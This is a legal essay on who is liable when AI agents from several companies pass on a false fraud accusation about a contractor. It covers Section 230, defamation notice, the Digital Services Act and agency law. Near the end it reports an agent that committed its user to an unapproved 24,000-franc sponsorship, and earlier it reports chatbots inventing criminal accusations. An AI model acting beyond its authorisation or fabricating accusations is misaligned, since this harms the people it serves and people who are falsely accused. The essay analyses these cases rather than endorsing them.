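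An objective standard fits section 581 fairly well. "Reason to know" depends on what a reasonable person would infer from the information, so a court would only have to decide whether Beta had the notice, not whether the summariser understood it. There is a good argument that Beta had it, because Beta gave the agent a job that a clerk would otherwise have done. If information in the agent's context did not count as Beta's, Beta could avoid having reason to know inconvenient facts by replacing its clerks with agents.

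The argument is weaker when the contradiction is on page 900 of an attachment, where a reasonable reader might also have missed it, than when it is two lines below the accusation. It is weaker still for a fact that the model might have recalled from its training. The Delaware draft on AI companies would remove these distinctions by presuming that a company knows whatever its agent can derive from its training. *Osmond* leans towards the opposite presumption, quoting an earlier decision's statement that there is "probably a presumption of ignorance" for distributors.

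Northgate would also need evidence of what the agent received. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that for every act of an agent, the law must be able to establish whom the agent acted for and who is liable, with evidence a court can rely on. It also argues that existing technical protocols do not supply these answers as fast as agents act. If Beta deletes its agent's context after each task, Northgate may be unable to prove the contradiction.

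A label helps Northgate less than a contradiction does. If Alpha marks its sentence "unverified", Beta can infer that nobody has checked the accusation, but not that it is false. Alpha might mark everything that way, in which case the label is no evidence about Northgate in particular. If Alpha marks only one finding in fifty, a reasonable person would be more suspicious of the marked one. Northgate could then rely on the second half of the definition, about acting on an assumption, or on the decisions that refer to a duty to investigate. It would have a fair chance if the accusation was serious and easy to check.

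A known error rate is usually even weaker evidence. Suppose Beta has audited 500 of Alpha's findings and found 10 wrong. This 2 per cent error rate gives Beta no reason to think the next finding is false, since that finding is very likely to be true. The figure would help Northgate more under the republication rule, because a jury could decide that a careful company would check accusations of crime if one finding in fifty was wrong.

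The details of the audit might change the answer. If 12 of the 500 findings had linked a firm to an offence only because the names were similar, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, Beta would have reason to distrust the next finding of that kind. Its position would resemble that of a bookshop that keeps stocking books from a publisher with a record of falsehoods. But if Alpha's message did not reveal how its agent had made the match, Beta could not have known that the sentence about Northgate was a finding of that kind.

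### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck's suit against Google has given a court a chance to consider what notice to an AI company might prove. He is suing over the output of Google's own AI, so Google is not in the position of a bookseller. For Google's motion to dismiss, both sides also treated him as a public figure, who must prove actual malice. Actual malice is harder to prove than reason to know, but much of the evidence would be the same.

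The judge had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true. As Adams recounts in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Starbuck learned in December 2023 that Google's Bard chatbot was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into Gemini, and he complained publicly again. Two days later the employee told him that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

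All 22 statements at issue came after those letters. The first five date from 14 August 2025, two days after the second letter, and the last from 17 October. They include false accusations of rape and stalking, an invented criminal record, and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg.

Google asked for dismissal on three grounds, and Adams rejected all of them on 24 July 2026. On publication, Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements or in what circumstances. Starbuck said that two people had approached him about things they had read in Google's AI, and that the AI's own output stated it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not credibly call the AI a habitual liar and also rely on that output. Adams replied that the allegation only had to be possible at this stage, and it was. Starbuck did not have to name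 the readers, and Delaware law did not require him to show that they believed what they read. Northgate's case there would therefore not depend on whether the buyer believed the claim.

To prove actual malice by an organisation, Supreme Court precedents require a claimant to show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. Google said that letters to its lawyers did not show this. Adams noted a lack of case law on how the requirement applies to AI. She declined to assume that the legal department had no part in policing the output, especially as managing such tools is a team effort. She found it possible that the letters had identified the same 22 statements, and that the responsible people had read the letters and could have acted but did not. The complaints about Bard might also be relevant, since Google had merged Bard into the later product.

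Google's third argument, on damages, was that Tennessee law applied and required Starbuck to allege actual harm. Adams found that emotional distress was enough in Tennessee and that Starbuck had described his in sufficient detail. She did not need to choose between the two states' laws, because Google did not argue that the claim failed under Delaware law.

The ruling leaves most of the hard questions open. Adams had not seen the two letters, so the ruling does not settle whether they identified any of the 22 statements. She also did not decide who at Google was responsible for the output, whether Google's warnings to users affect the case, or whether an AI's output can be defamatory, which Google had conceded only for the purposes of the motion. Google's three grounds for the motion did not include Section 230. Starbuck needed only a conceivable case at this stage, but at trial he will need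 clear and convincing evidence of actual malice.

The ruling still makes it harder for a company to argue early in a case that a complaint was addressed to the wrong department. Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* tentatively suggests that a company may have actual malice if it receives notice of a particular false output and refuses to act, and the ruling fits that view. In a 2025 post on The Volokh Conspiracy about Starbuck's complaint, Volokh adds that the knowledge has to be Google's and not the AI's. If courts follow him, a contradiction that only Beta's software has processed could matter under section 581 but still fail to prove actual malice, because no person doubted the claim.

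### Two statutes that deal with notice

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation, contains a version of this view. Under Article 6, a host, meaning a company that stores information supplied by its users, is not liable for illegal content if it has no actual knowledge of it and, where someone claims damages, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access to it. Article 16 sets out what a proper complaint contains, including the reasons for it and the exact location of the content. A complaint counts as giving the host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store.

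Northgate's complaint would probably pass this test, since comparing two registration numbers takes no legal skill, but a denial without documents might not. Beta and Gamma, however, would struggle to qualify as hosts. Article 6 covers storage at a user's request, and the EU's Court of Justice has refused the protection to services that play an active role giving them knowledge of, or control over, the content. A site where companies' agents post findings for other agents to collect would fit the description of a host better. If the site only stored Alpha's sentence, it could wait for a complaint before acting.

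Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, an agency that compiles reports on people for lenders, employers or insurers must follow reasonable procedures "to assure maximum possible accuracy", even if no one has complained. If a person disputes an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to reinvestigate free of charge, and it must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. It must also tell the company that supplied the entry about the dispute, and that company must investigate too. If the person asks, the agency must tell recent recipients of the report about the deletion.

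The Supreme Court considered a mistake very like Alpha's under this Act in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, offered lenders an alert that compared customers with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The alert compared only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez could not buy a car in his own name because the dealer's report flagged him as a potential match. All 8,185 people covered by the case had false alerts in their files, but the court let only 1,853 of them seek damages over TransUnion's procedures, because only their reports had gone to outside businesses.

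The Act would not help Northgate, because it protects individuals, not companies. But if Alpha's agent had confused two job applicants and Gamma had sold the resulting report to an employer, Gamma might well be a consumer reporting agency. It would then have had to take care over accuracy from the start, and a complaint to Gamma would have triggered an investigation at its supplier. This suits a pipeline better than the EU rule does, because removing a claim from one company's system leaves the copies that others hold. In return, the Act bars many defamation and negligence claims against agencies and their suppliers unless they acted with malice or a wilful intent to injure.

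### True claims removed and checks never made

A company that receives a complaint can protect itself by deleting the claim, even if the claim is true. Suppose the firm that the regulator really did fine writes to Beta and denies everything. Investigating would take Beta time, while deleting the claim would take almost none, and the next buyer might then hire a fraudulent roofer. Software makes the problem worse because it words the same claim differently each time. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh outlines a filter that would block a particular false claim once the company has notice of it. He concedes that the filter would probably block some harmless mentions of the person and miss some repetitions of the false claim. In another post there, he accepts that allowing any legal claims against AI companies will bring many more, sound or not.

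One answer is to require more detailed complaints. The James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* proposes that a chatbot's provider should be liable only if, among other conditions, the complaint identified the exact prompt and output, explained why the statement was false, and gave the provider enough context to check. The provider would then have a reasonable time to respond. However, the more exact a complaint has to be, the fewer victims of a multi-agent pipeline can make one. Starbuck could have met the standard by saving his conversations, but Northgate could not, because it never saw the messages that passed between the three agents.

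The EU's regulation also protects users whose content is removed. A host must usually give the user reasons, and online platforms must hear the user's complaint and suspend people who frequently submit plainly unfounded notices. The credit reporting rules protect true claims less, because an agency must delete an accurate entry if its supplier no longer has the evidence. The danger of removing true claims is probably smaller for Gamma than for a public website, because Gamma's customers pay to hear about fraudulent contractors and will go elsewhere if its reports leave them out.

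The other main objection is that the rule rewards ignorance. Prodigy, an online service that advertised itself as suitable for families, screened its bulletin boards with software and had volunteers remove offensive messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held that this editorial control made it a publisher, although its users were posting 60,000 messages a day. CompuServe, which exercised little or no control over Rumorville, had kept the protection of a distributor. The *Prodigy* judge thought that customers might pay enough for a controlled service to make up for the extra liability. Applied to agents, the same reasoning would treat Beta more harshly for checking Alpha's findings than for forwarding them blindly.

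Courts can deal with companies that deliberately avoid learning about errors. *Zdunek v. Thomas* holds that people who close their eyes to avoid seeing something are charged with knowledge of what they would have seen. If Beta's engineers switched off a contradiction detector because it kept finding contradictions, a court could treat Beta as knowing what the detector would have shown. But a company that never built a detector has not avoided any particular fact, and section 581 gives it little reason to build one. The two statutes handle checking somewhat better. Article 7 of the EU's regulation lets hosts look for illegal content in good faith without losing their protection for that reason alone, and the American credit rules make the failure to check a breach in itself. The US Congress dealt with the *Prodigy* problem differently in 1996 by passing Section 230, which a federal appeals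 court soon read, in *Zeran v. America Online*, as ruling out distributor liability online altogether.

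## The view that only the originator answers

The *Zeran* decision relied on Section 230(c)(1), under which courts may not treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". State-law claims, including defamation, fail if they conflict with this provision. In practice, victims can sue whoever wrote a false statement online but usually cannot sue the people and companies that passed it on.

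The Supreme Court of California examined most of these phrases in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006). An interactive computer service is a system that gives several people access to a server, which in practice includes websites as well as internet providers. A "user" is anyone who uses such a service. Beta and Gamma would qualify if they exchange findings over the internet.

Congress took the phrase "publisher or speaker" in Section 230 from defamation law. Companies remain responsible for their own promises. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a December 2025 Illinois appeal in which the court let a family sue Care.com, a site for hiring carers, over its own statements about background checks. If Gamma had told the buyer that it verified every accusation, the buyer could probably sue over that statement. Northgate, however, complains that Gamma published the accusation,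 and Section 230 was written to stop that kind of claim.

An "information content provider" is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that reaches people online. Because of the words "in part", a single false sentence can have several content providers. Section 230 protects none of them from a claim over that sentence, because it covers only information supplied by "another" provider. Most of the difficulty with AI agents comes from the words "in part" and "another".

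### From bulletin boards to reposted articles

An unidentified person posted an advertisement on an America Online bulletin board for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's home phone number. Zeran received death threats and told the company, but similar messages kept appearing. He argued that Congress had protected online services only from liability as publishers, so they were still liable as distributors once they had notice. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in 1997. It reasoned that a distributor with notice has to decide whether to publish, edit or withdraw the message, and those are a publisher's decisions. Zeran could still sue whoever had posted the messages, but he didn't know who that was.

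America Online had not picked the messages it carried, but the website operator in *Batzel v. Smith* (2003) had, in a case decided by the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. Smith emailed the operator of a museum-security website and accused Batzel of owning paintings that the Nazis might have stolen. The operator made some changes, posted the email and sent it to newsletter subscribers. The majority held that the operator did not lose protection by selecting the email, because choosing what to include is much the same as choosing what to remove. Judge Gould, dissenting, would have protected only people who took no active part in selecting an item. He warned that the majority had licensed "professional rumor-mongers and gossip-hounds".

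*Barrett* extended the protection to an individual who reposted an article on sites she did not run. Ilena Rosenthal received by email an article accusing a doctor, Timothy Polevoy, of stalking a Canadian radio producer, and she posted it unchanged on two newsgroups. According to the complaint, she also kept reposting messages after another doctor, Stephen Barrett, warned her that they were false. A lower court thought she could be liable as a distributor who had been warned. The state's supreme court reversed and refused to distinguish between active and passive users. One judge remarked that Rosenthal may have checked the claims much less carefully than a reasonable person would, but Section 230 protected her regardless.

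The judges wrote that the resulting blanket immunity for people who intentionally redistribute defamatory statements "has disturbing implications". They recognised that individuals don't face the volume of messages that makes screening so hard for a large service, but they left any change to Congress.

### What the originator still owes

The court in *Barrett* told the plaintiffs that they could still sue the originator. That helps them little unless the originator is liable for harm caused by later repetitions. Under the common law rule in section 576 of the Restatement, people who publish a defamatory statement are liable for harm from its repetition if the repetition was reasonably to be expected. Since Alpha could foresee that a customer would read its findings, it could owe Northgate damages for the cancelled contract even though Gamma delivered the report.

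Alpha might object that it wrote "appears to" and could not have expected Beta to delete those words. The objection is weak if Alpha knew that Beta's agent was a summariser, because summarisers drop words. It would be stronger if Beta's agent had reported a late filing as a fraud conviction.

Northgate also has to prove that Alpha was at fault. Suppose Alpha had tested its agent carefully and matched registration numbers, but a clerical error in a public database made the check fail. Gamma, meanwhile, had checked nothing, although a phone call to the regulator would have exposed the mistake. Alpha would owe nothing because it had taken reasonable care, and Gamma would owe nothing if Section 230 protected it. Under the republication rule, Northgate could at least sue Gamma for repeating the claim without checking it.

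### Is there "another" provider?

If Alpha runs all three agents, its report-writing agent receives the accusation from its research agent, but no other company has supplied anything. The statute defines a content provider as a "person or entity", and Alpha is the only one in the pipeline. In a separate opinion in *Barrett*, Justice Moreno read "another" as implying a genuine transfer of information between two independent parties. A message between two of Alpha's own programs is hard to describe that way.

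Alpha could reply that the research agent is an entity in its own right. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, raises this possibility for chatbots and cites Volokh's objection that immunity for an AI's libels would leave the victim with nobody to sue. On a similar question under federal hacking law, Techdirt reported in August 2026 that the Ninth Circuit considers a person, not an AI agent, to be the one who "accesses" a computer.

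Delaware's proposed AI companies would make Alpha's reply more plausible, because such a company would be a legal entity. Alpha could move its research agent into one, republish the findings and claim that "another" provider had supplied them. Northgate would then have to collect from a company that might own very little. Moreno anticipated a similar scheme, in which two parties agree that one with no money will pose as the author while the other merely repeats the claim. He would have denied them protection, but only because they had conspired to defame somebody, and nobody at Alpha planned to defame Northgate. Northgate would do better to argue that Alpha designed and instructed the agent, and was therefore responsible "in part" for what it wrote.

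In the original example the three companies are independent, so Beta and Gamma can at least say that the accusation began with another provider.

### Was a working message "provided" for publication?

In *Batzel*, the Ninth Circuit sent the case back because Smith might have meant his email only for the operator. The trial court had to decide whether the operator should reasonably have known that Smith intended the email for publication on the internet. If not, Smith had not "provided" it as the statute uses the word, and the operator had no protection.

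Agents send one another many messages that nobody intends to publish, such as leads and half-finished notes. If Alpha labelled its sentence "unchecked lead, not for circulation", Beta would have trouble relying on *Batzel*. Beta's position would be much stronger if Alpha's contract allowed it to use Alpha's findings in customers' reports, but a report sent privately to one buyer may not count as publication on the internet.

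The evidence that protects Beta would often hurt Alpha. A contract that lets Beta pass findings on suggests that Alpha provided them for publication and should have expected Beta to repeat them. A label forbidding circulation helps Alpha and hurts Beta. This makes it less likely that both companies escape responsibility, as long as Alpha was at fault and can pay.

### Does rewriting make Beta a co-creator?

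A company loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The Ninth Circuit developed this test in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). It gave the example of an editor who turns a harmless message into a libel by deleting "not" from a statement that somebody did not steal an artwork. Correcting the spelling of a message that was already libellous would not contribute to its illegality.

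Beta's deletion of "appears to" falls between these examples. Beta can argue that the deletion did not make Alpha's sentence unlawful, because expressing doubt rarely excuses an accusation and the sentence was therefore already defamatory. Courts have also repeatedly protected ordinary editing, and the operator in *Batzel* had made changes. Northgate can answer that "appears to have been fined" and "was fined" are different claims, and that the buyer might have checked the first one. In *Barrett* the court accepted that someone sufficiently involved in creating a post becomes an original source, but it did not need to decide how much involvement is enough, because Rosenthal had changed nothing.

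Gamma's position is worse if its agent added anything of its own. Goldman describes how Richard Brattin, a Missouri state senator, added a demand to close the border when he reposted a message that falsely linked a man to a shooting at a Super Bowl parade. In October 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss the resulting claim because the senator was responsible for his own post. Goldman agrees that Section 230 did not cover the added words, but argues that they were not false or misleading and so could not support the claim. On that view, adding a comment such as "avoid this contractor" would not automatically make Gamma liable for everything it had copied.

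A label can also be a contribution. In *Niedziela v. Viator* (2025), a woman injured on a tour sued the booking site that had listed it and given it a "Badge of Excellence". The court treated the badge as a possible material contribution because it expressed the site's own assessment. If Gamma's agent marks Alpha's accusation "verified" or gives it a confidence score of 95 per cent, Northgate could make the same argument. A count of how many databases contain the accusation would be easier to defend, because it reports what others have supplied without adding an assessment. Goldman dislikes the distinction between neutral and other tools, and thinks courts have used it badly.

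Working closely with the originator may also affect a company's protection. The Second Circuit held in August 2025 that EZ Lynk, which runs a type of app store for car software, could lose its protection because it had allegedly recruited and worked with the makers of tools for defeating emission controls. Beta could face a similar argument if it had helped Alpha train an agent to favour dramatic accusations, but just buying Alpha's findings should not be enough. According to Midpage, the court in *Calise v. Meta* found no material contribution where Meta had allegedly solicited and assisted scam advertisers.

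### AI-generated text in court

The most relevant rulings concern advertisements. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), scammers had impersonated a prominent businessman in adverts for fake cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's software determined how the finished adverts looked, and a federal court in California found a factual dispute about how much Meta had helped create them.

*Bouck v. Meta*, decided in the same district on 24 March 2026, dealt more directly with AI-generated text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. Scammers had used adverts on Facebook and Instagram to lure people into buying nearly worthless shares, and the victims alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the text. When a Reuters journalist tested one tool by asking for an advert about making 10 per cent a week, it produced new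 sales talk, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' prompts, but held that the resulting language was "still the creation of Meta".

Seeborg decided *Suddeth v. Meta* on the same day and reached the opposite result. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had shown fraudulent adverts to more people, not that its AI had written them. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge regarded this as helping to distribute content that the scammers alone had created, and that Section 230 barred the claim.

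Together, the two rulings suggest that an agent that sends Alpha's exact words to ten thousand customers may be safer from liability than one that rewrites them for a single buyer. This is odd from Northgate's point of view, since wider distribution may do more harm. It follows because protection under Section 230 depends on who created the information, not on how many people saw it.

*Bouck* should not carry too much weight. Seeborg was deciding whether the plaintiffs' allegations could proceed, and he dismissed the case on 11 June 2026 for another reason. If Meta had helped write the adverts, the suit concerned Meta's own false statements to people buying shares, and a federal securities statute barred state-law claims over such statements. A judge dismissed two similar suits on the same ground in July. Northgate would not face that obstacle, but no court in these cases finally held Meta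 liable for what its AI wrote.

The United States also has little legal authority on AI summaries. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's note from August, calls their protection an issue of first impression, meaning that no precedent settles it. The note points out that *Forrest* and *Bouck* set no fixed rule for how much an AI tool may contribute before protection ends. It contrasts them with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), where a court held that a website did not lose protection by using generative AI to moderate other people's posts. An agent that only removes doubtful claims from a pipeline therefore has a stronger case for protection than one that restates them.

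Many chatbot cases do not address the issue at all. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) observes that courts have generally handled them under ordinary rules on negligence, defective products or defamation, and gives *Walters* as an example. Krista Baughman points out in *Defamation by chatbot* that Wolf River Electric's suit over Google's AI Overviews may test the issue more directly. Baughman represents Starbuck against Google, so she has an interest in the answer.

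Courts also disagree about whether Section 230 protects companies whose software selects what people see. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that a personalised video feed could be TikTok's own expression and fall outside Section 230. A New York appeals court rejected that approach in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025) and treated recommendations as protected editing. If other courts follow *Anderson*, even an agent that copies claims word for word could expose its operator to liability by choosing which claims each customer receives.

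The protection has become less useful at the start of a lawsuit. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses to apply Section 230. According to Techdirt, the court treated Section 230 as a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns of long and expensive cases. A company in Beta's position might have to hand over its agent's records before an appeals court considered whether it was protected. Techdirt also mentions continuing talk in Congress of reforming or repealing the law.

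### Should the protection cover AI?

Even before *Bouck*, there was a strong argument that Section 230 does not cover claims an AI invents. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, report that an older version of ChatGPT falsely said a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suggest that the model may have made the connection because Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets. Although another provider supplied those articles, the model produced the accusation itself.

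Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, takes the same view of text that ChatGPT creates, according to Brown. So does Volokh, in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders welcomed the Bavarian ruling against Google over AI Overviews. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) quotes their warning that excusing businesses for faulty AI would be "a massive handout to companies".

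Henderson and colleagues nevertheless oppose both broad liability and broad immunity, which they think would give companies less reason to make their models safer. They want courts to look at how a system works, and they analyse systems that only quote sources separately from systems that retrieve documents and write new text about them. This suits pipelines well, because Beta could run a quoting agent that copies Alpha's error alongside a summarising agent that adds another, and a single rule for "AI" would treat the two the same.

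Brown accepts that Section 230 should not protect the providers of generative AI in most cases, but she opposes a 2023 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would deny them protection in all cases. She expects the bill would lead some companies, especially small ones, to withdraw useful products, and she prefers to let courts work out the details. Her argument is strongest for tools whose users have done much of the writing. Goldman has suggested that the law might treat the model and the person prompting it as co-creators, though this has no clear precedent.

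The law professor Jess Miers, whom Brown also quotes, thinks AI developers are at least partly the creators of what their chatbots write, which puts them outside Section 230's protection. Miers wants a new immunity designed for this mixed authorship, and finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. That objection would not help Alpha, because no user tricked its agent into accusing Northgate.

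### A new shield for relaying agents

Legislators could also protect companies like Beta and Gamma, whether or not Section 230 already does. A simple statute would make the operator of a relaying agent immune whenever the false claim began with another company's agent. Alpha would then owe Northgate compensation for the whole loss, and Beta and Gamma would owe nothing, even if they had rewritten the claim.

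One reason to want such a law is that Alpha's agent had read the regulator's notice and was in the best position to catch the mistake. Perry defends a similar rule for online repetition on economic grounds. A shield would also give Beta less reason to delete true accusations, and would let it look for contradictions in Alpha's findings without worrying that finding some would put it on notice.

However, several reasons for Section 230 apply poorly to a paid business report. The volume of messages is a weaker excuse for Beta than it was for America Online. Congress wanted to preserve a forum for "a true diversity of political discourse", and a private report about a roofing company adds little to such a forum. The shield also would not require Beta to screen anything, since the judges in *Barrett* said that immunity applies even when a service has not tried to regulate itself.

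The originator may also be harder to find than the author of an online post. Northgate sees at most Gamma's report, and Gamma may not know which of its suppliers first made the claim. A shield could therefore require a relaying company to identify its source and keep enough evidence for the victim to sue that source. It could also require proof that the source has insurance, so that companies could not assign risky research to a shell company with no assets.

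US copyright law offers a model for a narrower shield. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a service that hosts infringing material is protected if it did not know about the infringement and removes the material promptly after a proper notice. The person who posted the material can then ask the service to restore it. The judges in *Batzel* suggested that Congress might adopt something similar for defamation, but Congress had not done so by the time of *Barrett*.

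That model, applied to agents, might protect a company that passes on a claim unchanged, names its source and stops repeating the claim after a well-supported complaint. Beta would fail the first condition because it deleted "appears to", and Gamma would fail the second because it presented the accusation as its own. If both had copied the sentence exactly and named Alpha, they would have been protected until Northgate complained, and the complaint would have come too late to save the contract. Northgate would still depend on Alpha for compensation, so the narrower protection would be fair to victims only if Alpha could pay.

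## The view that the company running an agent answers for what it says

If companies are responsible for what their agents tell people, Northgate can start with Gamma, which sold the report, without tracing the accusation back to Alpha. On this view, Gamma cannot defend itself by explaining how its systems produced the sentence.

The case for ignoring which agent made the error is clearest when one company runs them all. Suppose Gamma ran the research agent and the summariser as well. Northgate could not tell which program confused the two firms, because only Gamma would have the records. Gamma also decided how many agents to use and whether an employee should read the report, and it kept the buyer's fee. If it had to pay only when an outsider could identify the faulty program, it could save money by making its pipeline harder to follow.

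### Employers, employees and software

The law already applies a similar rule to employers. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was careful. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing Co.* (1974), a reporter wrote a feature that falsely implied he had met a widow at her home. There was no evidence that his publisher knew this was false, but the US Supreme Court upheld the damages against the publisher because writing the feature was part of the reporter's job.

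The rule has limits. An employer is still liable if a delivery driver hits somebody while on a "detour", such as a stop for coffee, but usually not if the driver is on a "frolic", such as taking the van to another city to see a friend. Companies are also generally not liable for independent contractors, who choose their own methods. Outside employment, a principal is liable for wrongs that its agent commits within the authority the principal gave, or that the principal later approves.

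If Gamma's agent were an employee, Gamma would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that the accusation fell outside the scope of its job. The agent's whole job was to write reports on contractors, and an employee who does assigned work badly is still acting within the job.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs, for now, as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and not as agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt therefore uses agency law only to analyse the problems AI agents raise, without claiming that it applies to them directly. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat agency law as a list of harms and look to software engineering for ways to avoid them. A company can't threaten its software with dismissal, as an employer can a careless clerk, so it has to change what the software can do.

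A further difficulty is that vicarious liability holds one party responsible for a wrong committed by another. If a human researcher at Alpha had confused the two firms, Alpha would have been liable for the researcher's carelessness. An AI agent owes nobody a duty of care, so strictly speaking it has committed no wrong for Alpha to answer for.

A court could treat the agent as a tool and ask whether Alpha was careless in building or using it. Alpha might then avoid liability by showing that it tested the agent thoroughly. Or the court could judge the agent's work by the standard it would expect of a person doing the same job. Kolt quotes Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's view that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Under this second approach Alpha would probably be liable, because a person who linked a fraud fine to a firm without comparing registration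 numbers would have been careless.

The comparison with a human worker fits this view better, since it keeps Alpha from benefiting by automating the job. The comparison is harder to use in a defamation case, where a court would have to treat the software's mistake as the company's fault. In *Walters*, the judge looked only at how OpenAI had behaved.

### Choosing and supervising an agent

A company can also be liable for carelessly choosing or overseeing those who work for it. These rules, called negligent selection and negligent supervision, are easier to apply to software because the carelessness is the company's. Gabison and Xian suggest that a company's first choice of an AI agent raises a question of selection. Once that agent delegates parts of the job to other agents, the question is more likely to be one of supervision.

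They expect the supervision an agent needs to depend on the risk. An agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. An agent that can accuse a firm of fraud probably needs closer to the library agent's level of supervision. They add that if nobody can explain how a complex system failed, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself, which comes close to strict liability.

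Negligent supervision also fixes a flaw in the analogy with employment. Vicarious liability depends on control, so a company that doesn't control its agent could argue that the agent is like an independent contractor. *Governing AI Agents* cites a warning that accepting this argument would reward operators for failing to control their programs. Under negligent supervision, the company is liable because it failed to control the agent.

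Kolt would assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. He also points out that under agency law, courts expect more of human specialists. If they likewise expected more of specialised AI agents, the best-resourced developers might leave those agents to companies that would build them less safely.

California's AB 316, which the governor approved in October 2025, applies to defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), they may not use the system's autonomous operation as a defence in itself. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. In a Californian court, Gamma could not defend itself simply by saying that its agent acted alone, but it could argue that it took reasonable care and that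 Alpha made the mistake.

### False claims that harm nobody's reputation

Suppose Alpha's agent makes the opposite mistake and reports that Northgate is licensed to remove asbestos when it is not. This defames no one, but the buyer reads it in Gamma's report, hires Northgate, and later pays another firm $30,000 to redo the work.

The buyer could sue for negligent misrepresentation. As Yao summarises section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the claimant must show that the defendant, in the course of business, supplied false information for somebody's guidance without taking reasonable care, and that the claimant justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss. Gamma sold its report to guide this decision, so the dispute would be about whether Gamma took reasonable care and whether the buyer should have checked the licence.

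Alpha is harder to hold liable. Section 552 protects only the people a supplier means to guide and those to whom it knows its customer will pass the information. If Alpha knew that Beta's summaries ended up in reports for people hiring contractors, the buyer may be protected even though Alpha had never heard of the buyer. A stranger who found the report online a year later probably would not be protected.

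Northgate cannot use section 552 to recover its own losses. If Alpha's agent wrongly reported that Northgate had closed for the winter, the buyer would rely on the statement and Northgate would lose the job. Northgate would have to sue for injurious falsehood instead, which generally requires something like actual malice, and that is hard to prove when no person at Alpha read the statement.

The case against Air Canada was simpler, with one company and one customer. Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held in 2024 that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from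 a static page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one more than the other. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need any to hold the airline responsible for what the chatbot said. The decision applied the operator view, but a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and the case did not involve another company's agent.

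The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is unlikely to fill the gaps. It covers products, including software and AI, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. Its recitals exclude purely financial loss. So neither Northgate's lost contract nor a business customer's repair bill would qualify. A person who fell ill after following an agent's false medical claim might have a case, but would have to show that the software was defective, because under the recitals information is not itself a product.

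### Finding where an agent left its task

If a company answers only for what its agent did within its job, a court needs some way of telling when the agent left it. Yao proposes using the interaction log, a timestamped record of what people told an agent and what it did. The court would take the step that caused the harm and ask four questions:

- Does the log contain a goal that a human set?
- Does a chain of stated subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
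- Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

Yao takes one example from a *New York Times* report. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which served his goal but which he had not approved. Yao compares such a user to someone who hires an independent contractor and does not control the contractor's methods. The user would generally not be liable, and responsibility would shift towards the companies that let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for approval.

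If nothing in the log connects the human's goal to the harmful step, Yao treats the agent as on a frolic. The user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that let the agent depart from its task without checking. If the log is missing or incomplete, a court could draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging.

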